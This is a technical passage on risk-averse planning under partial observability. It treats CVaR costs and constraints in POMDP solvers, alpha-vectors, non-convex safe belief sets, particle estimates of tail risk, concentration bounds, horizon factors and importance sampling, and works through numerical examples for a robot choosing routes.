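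The problem becomes easy again if the robot can randomise. It ranks the aisles by reward per unit of risk and takes the fast route in the highest-ranked ones until the next aisle would exceed the limit, then randomises between routes in that aisle. More generally, the linear programme for expected-cost budgets has polynomial size when the horizon is constant, so the NP-hardness comes from requiring a deterministic policy.

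For designers who do require one, Khonji and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the best reward and never breaks the limit. It rounds the rewards to keep the number of possible totals manageable, then stores the lowest risk that achieves each total in each part of the tree. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree and in the accuracy, but the tree grows quickly with the horizon. With nine actions and ten observations, it has about 74,000 action sequences at a horizon of three and 597 million at a horizon of five. Khonji and colleagues also cite a proof that, if the horizon can grow with the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of the best reward, with or without a constraint, unless P = NP.

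Later work removes the need for a short horizon when the agent sees its state. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) does so for problems with "local" transitions, where only a few states at any one time can lead to the same later states. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, covers cost limits that must hold in expectation, with certainty, or at every moment. Neither result applies directly to a POMDP, because its belief MDP can have far too many states.

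### What the CVaR of the total cost adds

Static CVaR makes planning harder even when the agent sees its state and has no constraint to satisfy. In *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, Piribauer and Baier (2020) studied an agent that accumulates costs until it reaches a goal. Optimising the expected total takes polynomial time, but if individual costs can be positive or negative, optimising the total's CVaR is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. That problem concerns sequences like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is a fixed combination of the previous few, and asks whether every term is non-negative. In 2020, after decades of work, mathematicians still did not know whether any algorithm could always answer this question.

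If no cost is negative, an exponential-time algorithm exists. It relies on a *saturation point*, a total cost beyond which the agent can stop counting. Once the robot has used up its budget, every further unit of cost counts in full, so it only has to minimise the expected remaining cost. With negative costs, the robot could get back under budget later, so it may have to keep counting indefinitely.

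### Sequences of readings and α-vectors

For an online planner, the more immediate problem is the size of the belief tree. With ten observations per step, a single fixed policy leads to 100,000 observation sequences over five steps. The tree has 111,110 beliefs after the root, so with 200 particles in each, evaluating the policy takes about 22 million particle updates. Pariente and Indelman give the time as $O((MN)^L)$ for $M$ particles, $N$ sampled beliefs per step and $L$ steps, which would be $3.2\times10^{16}$ here. This upper bound is valid but very loose. Each belief has $M$ particles at every depth of the tree, so the time grows as $MN^L$.

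Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. A five-step policy assigns an action to each of 11,111 beliefs, so with three actions there are $3^{11{,}111}$ deterministic policies. The recursion avoids listing them all, but it still has to compute the value of 24.3 million beliefs at the deepest level.

Exact solvers for problems with finitely many states work on all beliefs at once, using *α-vectors* (unrelated to the tail fraction α). Each α-vector lists one complete plan's expected cost from each possible starting state. The plan's expected cost from a belief is the average of these costs weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable cost at each belief is the lowest value among these linear functions.

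To plan one step further, the solver combines each action with every way of choosing one old plan for each possible observation. This turns $K$ vectors into $|A|K^{|Z|}$. With three actions and two observations, the count grows from 3 after one step to 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million after four steps. Solvers discard vectors that are not the lowest at any belief, which often helps a great deal but is not guaranteed to.

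### The CVaR cost as a choice of threshold

The CVaR cost fits this method almost unchanged. For a fixed belief, consider the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula as the trial threshold $w$ rises. Between one state's cost and the next, the expression changes at the constant rate $1-P(X>w)/\alpha$. It never rises while $w$ is below the lowest cost, and it always rises once $w$ is above the highest. Its minimum must therefore occur at the cost of one of the states. The solver only has to try those values, which do not depend on the belief:

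$$c_\alpha(b,a)=\min_{i}\ \sum_s b(s)\Big[c(s_i,a)+\frac1\alpha\big(c(s,a)-c(s_i,a)\big)^+\Big].$$

Each choice of $i$ gives a linear function of the belief, so the CVaR cost is the minimum of at most $|S|$ linear functions. If a collision costs 100 and the trolley is in the lane with probability $p$, the CVaR cost at α = 0.2 is $\min(500p,\,100)$. This gives the values of 40 and 100 found earlier for the beliefs 0.081 and 0.584.

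Solvers for ρ-POMDPs with piecewise-linear rewards can therefore handle the CVaR cost, but it is simpler to treat each pair of an action and a threshold as a separate action, with the expression in square brackets as its ordinary state cost. The threshold does not affect how the state changes. Minimising over these pairs gives exactly the recursion for the CVaR cost, so an unmodified POMDP solver can find the optimal policy. The number of actions grows by a factor of at most $|S|$, so finite-horizon planning with the CVaR cost is still PSPACE-complete.

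The larger set of actions makes the solver slower. If each action in the previous example has two thresholds, three steps produce 279,936 vectors before pruning, instead of 2,187.

Iterated CVaR does not have this linear form. Suppose the robot takes one reading with the original sensor and then drives past whatever the result. The reading is "blocked" with probability $0.2+0.6p$, which is never below 0.2. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the next beliefs therefore consists entirely of the "blocked" belief, and the iterated CVaR is the expected cost there:

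$$\frac{80p}{0.2+0.6p}.$$

This is a curve in $p$, so no finite set of α-vectors can represent it exactly. Static CVaR keeps the linear form for each fixed threshold if it applies to the costs of the actual states and the solver adds the remaining budget to the hidden state. The number of hidden states then grows with the number of different total costs the robot can accumulate.

### Safe beliefs that become unsafe when mixed

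Limiting CVaR within each belief causes more trouble for a solver than minimising it. In one belief, the robot is certain to incur a cost of 5. In another, it has a 5% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.1, so both pass a limit of κ = 5. An equal mixture of the two has a 2.5% chance of a cost of 10 and a 50% chance of a cost of 5. Its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.025\times10+0.075\times5}{0.1}=6.25,$$

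so the mixture fails.

The set of beliefs that pass is therefore not convex. If $p_5$ and $p_{10}$ are the probabilities of the two costs, the CVaR is the lowest of the linear functions above, $50p_5+100p_{10}$, $5+50p_{10}$ and 10. A belief passes if any of these is at most 5. The first is at most 5 when $p_5+2p_{10}\le0.1$, and the second only when $p_{10}=0$. The set is the union of these two regions, and a mixture of one belief from each can lie outside both. A limit on expected cost or on the probability of failure gives a convex set, because each is a single linear condition on the belief.

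CVaR is concave in the belief, so a region of beliefs can contain unsafe ones even when all its corners are safe. A planner that checks only the corners can miss them. If every corner is unsafe, though, every belief between them is too, so checking the corners is enough to rule out the whole region.

The gap also affects the anytime planner of Zhitnikov and Indelman, which tests the predicted belief as well as the posterior beliefs. When the constraint is on the probability of being safe, a predicted belief can fail only if at least one posterior belief also fails. This doesn't hold for CVaR. For example, if a reading will leave the robot with one of the two beliefs above, the predicted belief scores 6.25 and fails, although both posterior beliefs pass. A designer who uses the planner with CVaR has to decide whether to keep the test of the predicted belief, since it can reject actions that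 the original constraint allows.

A hard limit also makes the value function jump. With the CVaR cost $\min(500p,\,100)$ and a limit of 50, the robot may drive past only when $p$ is at most 0.1. If driving is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4, the best value drops from 10 to 4 as $p$ passes 0.1. A finite set of α-vectors cannot reproduce this drop, because the maximum or minimum of finitely many linear functions is continuous. Any limit that forbids an action at some beliefs, including a limit on the probability of failure, can have this effect.

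### Too few particles in the tail

Particle planners avoid α-vectors but have to estimate the tail from a small sample. Suppose a region of dangerous states has probability 0.5% under the belief. The chance that 200 independent, equally weighted particles all miss it is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. The planner needs 598 particles for a 95% chance of placing at least one there.

If α = 0.01, only two of the 200 particles are in the tail. If the dangerous region has probability 0.005 and a loss of 100, and the loss is 0 everywhere else, the true CVaR is 0.005 × 100 / 0.01 = 50. The estimate is 0 if no particle lands in the region (probability about 37%), 50 if one does (about 37%), and 100 if two or more do (about 26%). The average estimate is about 45, which is slightly too low, but the larger problem is that the planner detects no danger more than a third of the time.

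In one test of the CVaR cost, Pariente and Indelman lowered α to 0.01 with 200 particles. On laser tag, their planner's score stayed at about 20 for every α of 0.5 or below, while the ordinary planner's rose from 14.6 at α = 1 to 167.1 at α = 0.01. This is encouraging, but the task does not test rare dangers, because a step in a danger zone brings the penalty one time in ten, far more often than one in a hundred.

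Concentration bounds limit how far an estimate of CVaR is likely to be from the true value. Pariente and Indelman collect two kinds. The older one, which Brown proved in 2007, assumes independent samples from a continuous distribution with known lower and upper limits. With probability at least 1 − η, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate from $N$ samples by no more than

$$(x_{\max}-x_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\eta)}{\alpha N}}.$$

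With 200 samples, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this error bound is 1.01 times the range of costs, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of the range takes about 20,500 samples.

Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound of 2019 does not require a continuous distribution, and for an upper bound on CVaR it needs only a known largest cost. It works by assuming that a probability of

$$g=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}}$$

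was missing from the sample and belongs at the largest possible cost. With 200 samples, $g$ is 0.087. If every sample costs nothing and the largest possible cost is 100, the upper bound at α = 0.1 is 0.087 × 100 / 0.1 = 87. At α = 0.01, the planner needs about 15,000 samples before the bound falls below 100 at all.

A more direct argument gives a tighter bound in this example. If 200 independent samples all have zero cost, then with 95% confidence the probability of a nonzero cost is at most 1.5%. This lowers the upper bound on the CVaR at α = 0.1 from 87 to 15. General bounds have to hold for distributions of every shape, so a planner can often use a sharper test when the event to avoid is known.

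None of these calculations applies directly to an ordinary particle filter, because its particles usually have unequal weights and resampling duplicates some of them, so the particles are no longer independent. Two hundred particles may contain much less information than 200 independent samples.

### Horizon factors in the published bounds

Errors in the tree also accumulate from step to step. The 2026 bounds for iterated CVaR and for the sampling error of the CVaR cost each contain a factor that depends on the horizon. The table gives both at α = 0.1.

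| Steps after the current one | Iterated CVaR | CVaR cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 123 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,234 | 10 |
| 5 | 12,345 | 15 |

The last entry is 5 + 4 × 10 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 1,000 + 10,000 for iterated CVaR and 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 for the CVaR cost. The bound for iterated CVaR also has α and a larger constant inside its square root, which together widen the gap by roughly another factor of ten.

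Suppose a designer wants to guarantee, with η = 0.05 and no discounting, that the true value after five steps exceeds the estimate by no more than the range of a one-step cost. The bounds then require sampling about 4,200 next beliefs at every step for the CVaR cost and about 870 billion for iterated CVaR. The tighter argument given earlier, which replaces the factor of 12,345 with 15, reduces the number for iterated CVaR to about 650,000. Most of the published gap therefore comes from the proof, but iterated CVaR still needs about 150 times as many samples as the CVaR cost. Even with 4,200 samples at every step, the tree would have more than $10^{18}$ beliefs.

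These are worst-case guarantees, not measured errors. An actual error cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest possible total costs, which here is only five times the range of a one-step cost.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) gives further evidence that the rapid growth is avoidable. It considers problems with finitely many visible states and a simulator that can draw the next state from any state and action. The number of samples its algorithm needs grows at most as $1/\alpha^2$ and as the fourth power of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper also proves that, for every algorithm, this number grows at least as $1/\alpha$ on some problems. The analysis uses the same property of CVaR that tightens the bound for POMDPs.

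The simulator is essential to this result. For an agent that learns only by running complete episodes, Deng and colleagues list an earlier lower bound that grows as $1/\alpha^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the effective horizon. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, that factor is a billion, compared with 100 for $1/\alpha^2$. In the example of a collision after three bad readings in a row, each with probability 0.1, an agent that runs whole drives sees the collision about once in a thousand drives. An agent with a simulator that can restart from any point can study each bad reading separately and needs only about ten samples to see each one. A belief-tree planner is closer to the agent with the simulator, because it can sample repeatedly from any belief it has reached. However, Deng and colleagues' sample count is proportional to the number of states, and a belief MDP has infinitely many.

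### Sampling dangerous states on purpose

*Importance sampling* puts more particles in the tail. The planner draws particles from a different distribution $q$ that favours dangerous states, then gives each particle the weight $b(s)/q(s)$ to correct for this. Early rejection of plans and simpler sensor models, both described earlier, reduce the work per plan but do not add particles to the tail.

For the region with a probability of 0.5%, the planner could draw each particle from inside the region with probability one half. Particles inside get a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, and those outside get 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. About 100 of the 200 particles then fall in the region instead of one, so the chance of missing it is negligible. The typical error in the region's estimated probability falls from about 100% of the true value to about 14%.

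The published guarantee for the CVaR cost gets worse even though the estimate in the tail improves, because the guarantee has to cover errors anywhere in the cost distribution. The number of particles it requires grows with the square of the largest ratio $b(s)/q(s)$, which rises from 1 to 1.99, so the guarantee now requires about four times as many.

Zhitnikov and Indelman use importance weights in their chance-constrained planner to correct the probabilities of observations, not to find rare dangers. Using them to find rare dangers requires the designer to know roughly where the dangerous states are and to be able to calculate their probability under the belief. This is easiest for the current belief, because for a danger several steps ahead the planner has to compute which present states could lead to it. If $q$ leaves out a dangerous region entirely, the ratio there is infinite, the guarantee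 no longer applies, and the planner will never sample a state from that region.

Resampling can also undo the benefit. A standard particle filter copies particles in proportion to their weights, and the 100 or so particles in the dangerous region have a combined weight of about 0.5%. After one round of resampling, on average one of the 200 particles is in that region. The filter therefore has to postpone resampling or keep some particles in the dangerous region, with weights that correct for the extra copies.
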